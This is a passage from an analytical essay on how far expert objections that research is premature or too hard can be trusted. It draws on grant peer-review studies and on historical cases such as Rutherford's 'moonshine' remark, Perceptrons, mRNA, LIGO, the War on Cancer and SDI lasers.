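Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real research grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 short proposals, which made 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

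Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest proposals scored 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones on a ten-point scale. The researchers think experts notice more in a familiar subject, and that much of what they notice is faults. The detailed pattern of scores didn't fit an explanation based on private interests, such as rivalry.

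An expert's list of ten problems with a proposal may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the proposal is worse than one in which a reviewer from a more distant field found three. The fair comparison is with other proposals that equally close experts have examined. The same applies when specialists call a problem in their field extraordinarily hard, because they see its difficulties much more clearly than those of the problems they would fund instead.

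The evaluators also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, although modest novelty raised scores. This finding is less secure than the one about expertise, because Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random but couldn't assign novelty. They accept that very novel proposals may have been worse bets.

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, avoided that difficulty by writing the proposals themselves. They recruited 605 experienced reviewers, who read two short summaries of imaginary projects and scored each as they would for the NIH. One summary described an excellent project with no weaknesses. The other described a project of the same significance and novelty, but with a risky plan, an inexperienced lead scientist, or both.

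When only the scientist was a risk, 65% of reviewers gave the risky project a worse overall score. That rose to 79% when only the plan was risky and 88% when both were. This is reasonable, since a project that may fail is worth less than one that won't. More surprisingly, a project's significance and novelty had less influence on its overall score when it was risky. Significance and novelty might justify taking a risk, so ideally reviewers would give them more weight when a project is risky.

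Gallo and Schmaling suggest that this may be because reviewers knew more about the risks than the benefits. The summaries said only that the work had high potential to help patients, but explained specifically that it couldn't continue if the first experiments revealed serious side effects. Proposals for early research often have this imbalance, because applicants can describe next year's obstacles far more precisely than benefits that may be twenty years away.

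Weaknesses in one part of a proposal also lowered reviewers' scores for other parts. Reviewers gave the risky projects worse marks for their research environment, even though its description was just as good. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* found the same kind of effect. Gallo and Schmaling used reviewers' general openness to new experience as a stand-in for risk tolerance, and it didn't predict the overall scores they gave. So this caution doesn't seem to come from a few timid reviewers whom an agency could replace.

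The experiment has limits. Reviewers read summaries of 300 to 400 words instead of full proposals, and didn't discuss them with a panel. Fewer than 8% of the people invited from each of two mailing lists completed the experiment.

### Risk and renewal at the NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for the same caution in real decisions. They studied 103,164 funding cycles of the NIH's standard research grants between 1980 and 2015. Scientists can compete to renew a grant when a cycle ends, and they tested whether riskier grants were renewed less often, after allowing for differences between scientists, institutions and grants. There is no agreed measure of scientific risk, so they used four.

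| What made a grant risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|
| Its results were extreme, either very successful or very poor | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Its findings disrupted earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points lower |
| The scientist had moved away from their earlier research | 6.9 points lower |
| Few others in the field were studying the same thing | 4.0 points lower |

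Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the riskiest grants were about 10% to 24% less likely, in relative terms, to be renewed. The penalty was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger for more novel research.

Novelty by itself was associated with higher renewal rates. NIH reviewers seem to have welcomed projects that were new but still very likely to work. They seem more wary of projects that might fail than of new ideas, and the risk of failure is what a tractability objection is about.

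Panels may be right to penalize risk, because scientists can be overconfident about their own projects and there are good reasons to turn down some risky ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is too large, partly because, among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the risky ones more often. This suggests that risky grants had to meet a higher standard to be renewed. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because risky research may produce more patentable results even when the standard is the same.

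The study has other limits. It covers only projects that had already won one grant, so it misses those that panels rejected at the start. That probably makes the estimated penalty too small. Azoulay and Greenblatt also judged risk from what a grant's first cycle produced. Some grants with extreme results had failed, and even a panel that was not averse to risk might refuse to renew them.

Funding panels can affect research without rejecting anything, because scientists who expect panels to punish risk may never submit their bolder ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a programme that made funding decisions quickly. In it, 78% said they would change their research significantly if they were free of funding agencies' demands, for example by taking on more ambitious work or testing hypotheses that others think unlikely. After some years of holding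 such ideas back, scientists can easily come to believe the work is impossible when the original obstacle was that nobody would fund it.

### Averaging the scores

A panel can be more cautious than any of its members. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of ten. The first gets 7 from everyone. The second gets 10, 10, 6, 4 and 3, which averages 6.6. An agency that funds the proposal with the higher average will choose the first, even though two reviewers thought the second was outstanding and none thought that of the first.

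Averaging makes sense if each score measures how much the reviewer expects the project to achieve, but a scale that stops at 10 can't measure that for a possible breakthrough. If the two enthusiasts thought the project had a fair chance of a result worth fifty ordinary papers, they couldn't show it in their scores, while the sceptics could still pull the average down.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between projects with different sets of review scores. The researchers systematically preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed more. This preference was strongest among those who knew most about a subject, and it weakened but didn't disappear as budgets got tighter. Carson and colleagues estimate that following these preferences instead of simple averages would change the decision on about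 a tenth of projects.

A panel's rejection can give a false impression of what its members think. Several may have wanted to go ahead, even if the decision is reported as "the experts decided it was too risky."

### Evidence in favour of reviewers

*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a 2018 review of the research, concludes that peer review is "probably anti-innovation". Other evidence suggests that reviewers' doubts often have some merit.

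In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the review scores of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants with what the grants produced. Among scientists with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. Reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' track records.

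A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the best-scoring grants in these data and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within that group. The two findings are compatible if reviewers can recognise weak proposals but are much worse at ranking good ones. Because little money is available, agencies mostly make them rank good ones. Both analyses leave out rejected proposals, so they can't show how many great projects reviewers missed.

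Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found in 2022 that some reviewers favour novelty. They examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics, and measured novelty by whether a paper cited unusual combinations of journals. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted.

Journal reviewers, however, see finished work, so they don't have to guess whether the method will succeed. This could explain why novelty seems to help manuscripts, even though highly novel proposals did badly in Boudreau and colleagues' competition. If so, a pilot study may help an untried idea more than a longer argument for its importance, because reviewers can then judge feasibility partly from results.

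### Telling interest from caution

Self-interest and caution lead to different predictions about who will object. If self-interest drives the objections, people with something at stake should object more than equally well-informed people without it, and they should be more lenient towards equally uncertain work that helps them. The articles on passive smoking fit the first prediction very well. If caution drives the objections, people with nothing at stake should object too. Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers did, and they were very unlikely to be protecting their own grants because the projects they reviewed were hypothetical. If averaging is responsible, some individual scores will show strong support that the final decision hides.

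Harsh criticism from experts close to the topic is the hardest pattern to interpret, because rivals and honest specialists both find many faults. It helps to check whether the faults are real and whether the same experts are as severe with their allies' proposals. Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that honest severity is common, at least when reviewers don't know whose work they are reading.

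People often have only a rejection to go on, which is poor evidence that reviewers penalised an idea for being risky. Supporters of rejected ideas often cite cases such as mRNA vaccines, whose pioneers had trouble getting grants. But the NIH rejects most proposals of every kind, funding fewer than one in six, according to Boudreau and colleagues. Suppose a panel funds one ordinary proposal in six and is 20% less likely to fund a risky one. It then rejects 83% of ordinary proposals and 87% of risky ones. If you thought there was a 50% chance that a panel penalised risk in this way, seeing it reject one risky proposal should raise that to only 51%. The rejection is almost as poor evidence that the project was too hard or too early, since the panel also rejected many projects that it thought would work.

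## Historical objections that turned out wrong

People whose ideas are rejected often cite experts who were famously wrong about someone else's idea. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and 12 years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. Cases like this help explain how able people make such mistakes, but they are poor evidence of how often people make them.

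### Selection and hindsight

Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 proposals as too early or too hard, and they are right about 950. If writers later describe half of the 50 mistakes but only 1% of the correct dismissals, readers will hear about 25 mistakes and about 10 correct dismissals. Mistakes will then make up more than 70% of the cases readers hear about, compared with 5% of all cases.

Some sceptics of atomic energy were right but have been forgotten. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered in 1900 whether disks of radium would soon light bicycle lamps. A few years later, newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. Anyone who called the radium car impractical was right.

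There is also a bias in the other direction, because we usually find out that a dismissal was mistaken when someone does the work anyway, as happened in all four cases below. If an objection persuades everyone, the work may never happen and the objection will still look correct. Rejection does seem to discourage people. *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes evidence that early-career scientists turned away by the European Research Council later did less highly novel work than those it funded. So we can't work out the error rate in either direction from famous cases.

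Hindsight can also make an objection look less reasonable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure 19th-century war and told some of them how it ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Readers today know how Rutherford's case turned out, so they may also overestimate how predictable it was. An expert who gives an idea a 5% chance may be reasoning well even if the idea succeeds, since about one in 20 such ideas should.

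### Rutherford and atomic energy

Rutherford made his remark on September 11, 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used a particle accelerator at Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory to split lithium nuclei with protons, and newspapers had predicted an end to tiresome manual labour.

Reports differ on what Rutherford claimed. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he said it was moonshine to think we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Nature's report left out this condition and called such expectations "the merest moonshine", according to the physics blog post *Advent calendar 23* (2011). A cable in a New Zealand newspaper, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), went further, reporting that experiments had proved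 the hopes to be moonshine. In a biography published in 1939, he adds that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale. The claim about present means and knowledge was true, but the prediction in the biography proved false in the 1950s, when nuclear power stations began to supply electricity.

He had a good reason. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the accelerator used about six million times as much energy as it released. Even a machine a million times more efficient would have used more energy than it released. *Advent calendar 23* calls his judgement perfectly reasonable in this context.

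Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He later said he was crossing a street when he thought of a way around the problem. If a nucleus of some element releases two neutrons when one neutron splits it, those two can split two more nuclei, which release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings, one neutron has become about 10²⁴, enough to split every atom in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction supplies its own neutrons, so nobody has to spend energy accelerating a particle for each split, and it no longer matters that proton beams rarely hit a nucleus.

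Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in the spring of 1934. In a March 1934 letter to the head of Britain's General Electric Company, he accepted that physicists had conclusive arguments against producing atomic energy "at present", but wondered whether they had missed the point. The company later turned down his related proposal to make artificial radium for medical use, calling it neither new nor practical. Szilard replied that the company had underestimated the efficiency of the process by a factor of at least ten million. The company apologised for a mistake about who had discovered the underlying effect, but didn't change its decision.

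Szilard couldn't say which element would work in a nuclear chain reaction. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 known elements, but couldn't raise it. Uranium turned out to work. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded it with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Physicists soon showed that the splitting also released neutrons, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in 1942.

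A neutral observer in 1933 could have noticed that Rutherford's calculation applied only to charged particles. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before, and nuclei don't repel neutrons because they have no charge. Badash and colleagues add that physicists already had good enough data on atomic masses to see that splitting heavy nuclei would release energy, though hardly anyone seems to have considered it. But nobody knew of a reaction that produced more neutrons than it used, so the observer would still have had good reason to doubt that atomic power was coming soon.

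In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau named both the method that failed and the discovery that would change his mind. He said that nuclear energy looked like science fiction with charged particles, but that a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons would solve the problem. Rutherford also came to see potential in neutrons. In January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy.

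There is little evidence of a motive. Badash and colleagues think irritation at wild speculation "probably" prompted the moonshine remark, and Rutherford did consider loose talk about the dangers of science unhelpful to its progress. Around 1930 he had told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear transformations might one day matter to Britain's defence. He may have been more open to the idea in private, but Badash and colleagues can't tell whether the comment was more than idle chatter. In a late interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller recalled that Rutherford's scorn was aimed at Szilard. This conflicts with Szilard's account, in which his idea came to him after the speech.

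In the 1920s, Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, objected to people who frightened the public with talk of scientists blowing up the world. He was worried about public support for science. He argued that only heavy, radioactive elements would release energy by breaking up, and that these made up less than 1% of matter. As Badash and colleagues point out, he ignored the energy from fusing light elements, and even 1% of the earth's crust is an enormous amount of material. His contemporaries could have found both flaws without knowing about fission.

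### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early machine that learned from examples. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. When it makes a mistake, a rule adjusts the weights. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such a machine can't learn some simple things.

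The easiest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and asks for "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The machine has to satisfy four conditions:

- w₁ > t, to say yes when only the first input is 1
- w₂ > t, to say yes when only the second is 1
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, to say no when both are 1
- 0 ≤ t, to say no when neither is

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. That contradicts the third condition, so training can't find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

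Minsky and Papert studied a more powerful machine, which first passes an image through fixed detectors and then weighs their outputs. They proved that to tell whether an image has an odd number of black points, the machine needs at least one detector that looks at every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that look at more points as the image grows. The machine therefore couldn't make these judgements by combining small local observations, although that approach had been much of its appeal.

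These theorems are correct, but they don't apply to networks with several layers of adjustable units. A second layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third turns on if the first is on and the second is off. Researchers already knew that layered networks could compute such functions, but they lacked a good way to train them.

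Minsky and Papert wrote in *Perceptrons* that in their "intuitive judgment" the extension to layered networks would be "sterile", but they called it an important research problem to find out whether they were right. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. They could have avoided this mistake in reasoning by checking which machines the theorems covered. It is the same mistake as reading a barrier result for one way of multiplying matrices as a limit on all of them.

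The intuitive judgement was also wrong, but more reasonable. Researchers had tried for years to train layered networks, with little success, and some leading groups had moved on before the book came out. Backpropagation, the method that eventually worked, starts from the error in the output and calculates backwards how much each weight contributed to it. It needs units whose output changes smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold. Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in his 1974 thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Layered networks trained this way are now the basis of most AI.

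We don't know how much time the field lost. One commenter on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that neural networks need so much silicon that they would have been unaffordable 20 years earlier. If so, the objection that the research was too early might have been sound in 1969, even though the popular objection that it was too hard wasn't. But researchers didn't need to wait for cheaper chips to look for a training method, because they could have tested one on small networks.

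This case has the best evidence of hostility. Nearly 20 years later, in *One AI or Many?*, Papert admitted that there had been some hostility behind his book with Minsky, and that part of their drive came from seeing money and effort wasted on perceptrons. He said that most of their drive came from deeper questions about computation, but warned that he was not a neutral observer. He also made fun of the standard story by retelling it as a fairy tale. In his version, two sister sciences, one based on the brain and one on computer programs, get on well until DARPA arrives with the Defense Department's research money. The artificial sister then grows jealous and sends Minsky and Papert to kill the other.

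One of the authors acknowledged wanting to change where the money went. That they wanted it for their own approach is an allegation. Neither motive affects the theorems, but a motive gave readers a reason to look hard at the one sentence in which Minsky and Papert relied on intuition.

### Messenger RNA

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. If doctors could deliver synthetic mRNA to a patient's cells, those cells could make a missing protein, or a harmless piece of a virus that trains the immune system. In 1990 researchers in Wisconsin showed that mouse muscle injected with mRNA made protein. Around the same time, Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, began applying for grants to develop mRNA treatments. Reviewers repeatedly turned her down, and in 1995 the university demoted her.

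Franzoni and Veugelers cite the mRNA pioneers' struggle for support as a reason to ask whether funders take enough risks. But the reviewers' objections are hard to judge because the NIH keeps its reviews of unfunded applications confidential, and the public account comes mainly from Karikó and her colleagues. The scientific doubts of the time are better known. Enzymes break mRNA down quickly, cells made little protein from it, and it could cause inflammation. DNA seemed a better choice for gene therapy because its effects could last.

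These problems were real. In the late 1990s Karikó began working with Drew Weissman, an immunologist at the same university. They found that synthetic mRNA set off an inflammatory response in human immune cells, but another type of RNA, which cells chemically modify much more, did not. In 2005 they reported that replacing uridine, one of mRNA's four building blocks, with a slightly altered version largely prevented the response. They later found that the change also made cells produce more protein.

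In 2020, two vaccines using modified mRNA proved about 95% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, and Karikó and Weissman shared a Nobel Prize in 2023 for their work on the modification. CureVac's vaccine, which used unmodified mRNA, was only 48% effective in its 2021 trial. CureVac also used a lower dose and faced newer variants of the virus, so the modification may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits the view that the early sceptics were right about unmodified mRNA, the kind they knew. The successful vaccines also depended on tiny fat particles that protect the mRNA and carry it into cells, which other researchers developed over many years.

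A reviewer in 1992 could reasonably have doubted that mRNA treatments would work soon. That doubt was a weaker reason to refuse a small grant, since one purpose of such a grant is to find out whether a problem like inflammation has a solution. In 2005 Karikó and Weissman published a way to deal with part of the general objection, which made it much harder to defend, but their paper attracted little attention at first.

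There is no good evidence that reviewers were protecting their own interests. Some may have favoured DNA because they worked on it, but that is speculation. The NIH also turned down most proposals of every kind, and its grants to Weissman helped pay for the work that succeeded. The university had a clearer interest, because it depended on its researchers to bring in grants, but it could demote a researcher for failing to do so without believing that mRNA was hopeless. Franzoni and Veugelers list wider pressures that make science conservative, such as the demand for quick results, but caution that many of these explanations remain unproved.

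### LIGO

Violent events such as black hole collisions send out ripples in space called gravitational waves. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) uses lasers to search for them in two L-shaped detectors, one in Louisiana and one in Washington state. A passing wave stretches one arm of the L and shortens the other. The first detectors were designed to detect a change in length of about one part in 10²¹, which over a four-kilometre arm is several hundred times smaller than a proton.

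In 1990 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked Congress to fund LIGO, which would cost $211 million in total. *Dissonant Chords* (Bartusiak, 2000) describes the opposition. The sum was twice the NSF's whole astronomy budget, and many astronomers wanted it spent on telescopes. Tony Tyson, an astrophysicist at Bell Labs who had once searched for gravitational waves, told a House committee that LIGO was "premature". He said it would have to be up to 100,000 times as sensitive as the Caltech prototype to produce important astronomical data, and that too many engineering problems remained. According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, Tyson also thought the money would do more good in small projects.

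The field also had a bad record. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber announced signals that nobody else could confirm. Even LIGO's supporters had called it premature. Richard Isaacson, who oversaw gravity research at the NSF, said the first plans from Caltech and MIT in the mid-1980s weren't ready. The NSF responded by paying for more development and setting up a review panel, which included Richard Garwin, a critic of Weber's who had openly questioned building a large observatory so soon. After a week of hearings in 1986 and much internal debate, the panel unanimously recommended building two large detectors, and Garwin's agreement was better evidence than another supporter's would have been.

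Congress nearly stopped LIGO. Inside Science's *How To Kill A Gravitational Wave* (2016) recounts that a House subcommittee cut the 1990 funding request to zero, and that the next year the House passed a bill prohibiting construction. LIGO survived partly because legislators from Louisiana and Washington wanted the jobs.

We can compare the critics' forecasts with those in an early Physics Today report, *Searching for gravity waves with interferometers*, and in the team's 1992 paper, *LIGO*.

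| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Supporters, early on: detectors for $50–60 million, running as early as 1991 | The construction estimate had reached $211 million by 1990 |
| LIGO team, 1992: searches would begin in 1998 | Searches began in 2002 |
| Tyson, 1991: LIGO wouldn't be sensitive enough to detect the waves it was looking for | The first detectors found nothing, but their upgraded successors found a signal in September 2015 |
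| The astrophysicist Joseph Silk: observing distant black hole mergers would take a second generation of detectors, at vastly greater cost | It took a second generation, but the upgrade cost the NSF only about $205 million |

The critics' predictions about LIGO's early performance were more accurate than its supporters' predictions about its schedule. The final cost was around $1.1 billion, according to Inside Science, though that covers much more than the original construction.

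Tyson's factor of 100,000 made the problem look harder than it was. LIGO's arms were to be 100 times as long as the prototype's, and a gravitational wave changes an arm's length in proportion to that length. If the mirrors were just as steady, the longer arms would provide a factor of 100, leaving a factor of 1,000 to come from better lasers, mirrors and protection from vibration. That was still a very large improvement, but a neutral observer could have done this calculation in 1991.

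The main disagreement was about what to do first. Tyson wanted to solve the engineering problems first, while Rainer Weiss of MIT, one of LIGO's founders, wanted to build the large facility and then improve the instruments inside it. Weiss's plan fixed the site and the vacuum tubes but allowed the lasers and mirrors to be replaced, so the usual argument for waiting applied to only part of the project. Silk's cost forecast was wrong largely because engineers could put the second generation of instruments in the same tubes. We can't tell whether Tyson's slower approach would have detected gravitational waves sooner or more cheaply.

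The detection was also partly due to luck. The team had mainly counted on detecting colliding neutron stars, but the first signal came from two black holes, each about 30 times as massive as the sun. Overbye (2025) recalls in *Happy Birthday, LIGO. Now Drop Dead* that many astronomers once doubted that black holes existed.

The astronomers' interest was open, because they argued in public that telescopes should get the money. LIGO's supporters replied that its construction funds were separate from the NSF's regular budget, so cancelling it might not have paid for a single telescope. Nothing shows that the astronomers' interest distorted their technical judgement, and the forecasts in the table suggest that any distortion was small. The detection also didn't prove them wrong about priorities, because that would require an estimate of what other projects would have found with the same money.

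### What the mistaken objections share

Each objection was largely right about one version of an idea. Proton beams use more energy than they release, a single-layer perceptron can't solve the two-input problem, unmodified mRNA causes inflammation, and the first LIGO detectors found nothing. People went wrong when they assumed that every version would fail because the one they knew had failed. Readers of *Perceptrons* had the least excuse, because the book left the question of layered networks open. Rutherford made this mistake only if he really said "ever". The early doubts about mRNA were mostly reasonable before a later discovery answered them, and LIGO's critics made a defensible choice about what to build first.

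The sceptics' reasons also helped the people who proved them wrong. Szilard needed a reaction that didn't depend on aiming protons, and Karikó and Weissman needed RNA that didn't cause inflammation. In both cases, a precise account of why the known method failed nearly described what to look for next. Someone who says only that a problem is too hard gives other researchers no such guidance.

The objections differed most in how much money it would have taken to test them. Szilard wanted £2,000 and Karikó wanted ordinary grants, so even a small chance of success could have justified funding them. LIGO needed $211 million before anyone could find out whether it worked, so its critics could reasonably demand much stronger evidence. The NSF sensibly funded years of development first, which let the team reduce the risk before Congress had to decide.

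An objector who generalises from failed methods still has to explain why other methods would fail. But generalising in this way does not mean the objection is probably wrong. Many correct objections have to do it, since the failure of known methods is often the best evidence available.

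## Historical objections that turned out right

In 1971 many American scientists opposed a national campaign to cure cancer because nobody knew enough about how cancer works. They turned out to be largely right, as did the critics of laser weapons against nuclear missiles, of early machine translation, and of machines that would build things molecule by molecule. These cases illustrate what a good objection looked like before anyone knew the outcome. They don't show how often such critics are right, because they are as hand-picked as the mistaken objections.

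### The War on Cancer

In his 1971 State of the Union message, President Nixon asked for another $100 million for cancer research and for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken astronauts to the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) describes how a small group of private citizens led by Mary Lasker got the law through Congress, although the NIH and most biomedical scientists opposed it.

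The campaign's supporters also argued that the time was right. A panel advising the Senate said that the past decade's discoveries had opened up far more promising research than ever before. The most exciting discovery came in 1970, when Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately found an enzyme that lets some viruses copy their RNA into DNA. This explained how such a virus could permanently turn a cell cancerous. Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* (1971) reported great optimism but warned that no cure was in sight.

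Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, was among the first to follow up the discovery. Within days of hearing about it, he had found the enzyme in eight cancer viruses. Yet he thought an all-out effort was premature. *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer* (Cook, 2010) quotes him comparing it to trying to land on the moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". He was answering Nixon's comparison. The moon landing's engineers already knew the physics, but cancer researchers didn't know what made a cell cancerous. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted a "massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity".

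The critics had different interests in the campaign. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* reports that many leading scientists feared it would draw attention away from other research. The NIH stood to lose its best-funded institute, because the panel wanted a separate cancer agency. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist and Nobel laureate, had supported that agency but changed his mind. He wanted to keep all health research together and thought prevention a more promising target than cure, according to the Palo Alto Times' *Stanford geneticist urges research* (1971). Spiegelman probably stood to gain from the campaign, because the National Cancer Institute was already paying for some of his work on viruses. That made his objection more credible than one from a scientist who expected to lose money.

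The institute had already tried this approach in a program to find human cancer viruses, which it had run since 1964 using planning methods from space and military projects. The program's annual budget had grown from $10 million to $49 million. *Special Virus Cancer Program*, a news article that *Science* published the day after Nixon signed the act, reported that virologists thought poorly of it. Three of its teams had each announced a probable human cancer virus that year, but rival laboratories thought one was a mouse virus and another a cat virus. Critics said that most of the important discoveries had come from scientists on ordinary grants, and one insider thought grants could have paid for the same work at a sixth to a tenth of the cost. Nearly all the critics spoke anonymously, and many said they feared losing their funding. We therefore can't check what they stood to gain, but they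 took a risk by speaking to a reporter at all.

None of the three viruses turned out to be a major cause of human cancer. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising for 20 years after the act. It has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke and partly because doctors detect cancer earlier and treat it better. About 70% of patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, compared with about half in the mid-1970s, although earlier diagnosis inflates that improvement. Doctors in 2026 can cure many cancers, but more than 600,000 Americans still die of the disease each year.

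The money did help produce the missing knowledge. In 1976 Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, whose laboratory had some support from the virus programme, reported that a cancer gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. This led researchers to look for human genes that cause cancer when they are damaged. One was RAS, which Rechsteiner later cited as a discovery that had produced no therapy. Researchers had identified the right target by 1982, when they found a mutated RAS gene in a human tumour, but US regulators did not approve the first drug aimed directly at a RAS mutation until 2021.

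Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* credits the act with a network of cancer centres and a large increase in research funding. The same work on viruses helped scientists to identify HIV in 1983. The critics could reply that ordinary grants would have produced all this for less, which is impossible to test. Congress also met one of their objections by keeping the cancer institute inside the NIH, so the campaign they opposed never went ahead in full.

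Spiegelman was right that an all-out push for a cure was premature. But much of the extra money paid for the basic biology he thought was missing, so his being right doesn't mean the money was wasted.

### Lasers against missiles

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to develop a defence that could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars" to its critics, was expected to rely heavily on directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams. Physicists disagreed so sharply about these weapons that their professional body, the American Physical Society (APS), commissioned a study.

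The panel was in a good position to judge. According to *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, a senior Pentagon official encouraged the study and the panel saw classified information. Its chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Several members worked at military or nuclear weapons laboratories.

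In 1987, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, described how far each kind of beam was from what a missile defence would need.

| Type of beam | Improvement needed |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | At least 100 times the power (later corrected to 20 times) |
| Iodine laser | At least 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser, which fires ultraviolet pulses | At least 10,000 times the energy per pulse |
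| Electron beam | At least 1,000 times the average power, as well as longer pulses and a higher voltage |
| Free-electron and X-ray lasers | Tests of basic physical ideas |

Engineers would have had to achieve many such improvements together. For example, a laser on the ground needed a mirror that could change shape to cancel out distortion by the air. Experimental mirrors had used fewer than 100 moving elements, but a weapon needed more than 10,000. The attacker could adapt too. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that Soviet missiles could release at least half a million warheads and decoys. If the defence destroyed 80% of the missiles before they released anything, it would still face about 100,000 objects.

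The panel found too little information to decide whether the weapons were possible, and estimated that an informed decision would require at least a decade of intensive research.

The dispute became political. The day after the report came out, the APS Council, the society's governing body, said that there should be no early commitment to deploying SDI and that SDI should not control arms negotiations. Thousands of scientists had already pledged to refuse SDI money. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which managed SDI, collected the reactions in *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987). Frederick Seitz, a former APS president who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, accused the Council of making a political declaration. He compared the society's publishing standards with the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis.

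Two physicists from the nuclear weapons laboratories, Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan, made a better argument. They listed errors in the report, often by factors of 10 to 100, and said that every one made missile defence look harder than it was. They suggested that the panel had failed to check results that agreed with its intuition. The charge is plausible, since experiments show that people examine welcome results less carefully. If a report contains five independent errors, each equally likely to favour either side, the chance that all five favour the same side is 1 in 16. But Wood and Canavan believed in missile defence and had reason to look for errors that made it seem too hard, so their list could have been one-sided even if the report's errors weren't.

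To settle this, the two sides checked the numbers in public that November. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), the panel's chairmen admitted that they had understated the power of existing chemical lasers, which fell short by a factor of 20, not 100. They blamed changes in the secrecy rules during the official review of the report, and corrected the published version.

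The panel's chairmen did not concede the point on free-electron lasers. Canavan calculated that such a laser needed 4 megawatts, while the report's figure was 1,000. Most of the difference came from how many lasers each side assumed. Fifty lasers like Canavan's would need 200 megawatts. The panel had assumed one large laser on the ground, with mirrors in space to relay its beam. The chairmen argued that the longer path would require at least five times as much power, which brings the total to 1,000 megawatts.

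The panel's weakest claim was its timetable of "a decade or more". SDI's managers pointed out that the report contained no analysis to support it, and Petras Avizonis, a panel member from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, thought ten years was an overgeneralisation. He also stressed, correctly, that no basic science ruled the weapons out, but the panel hadn't claimed otherwise.

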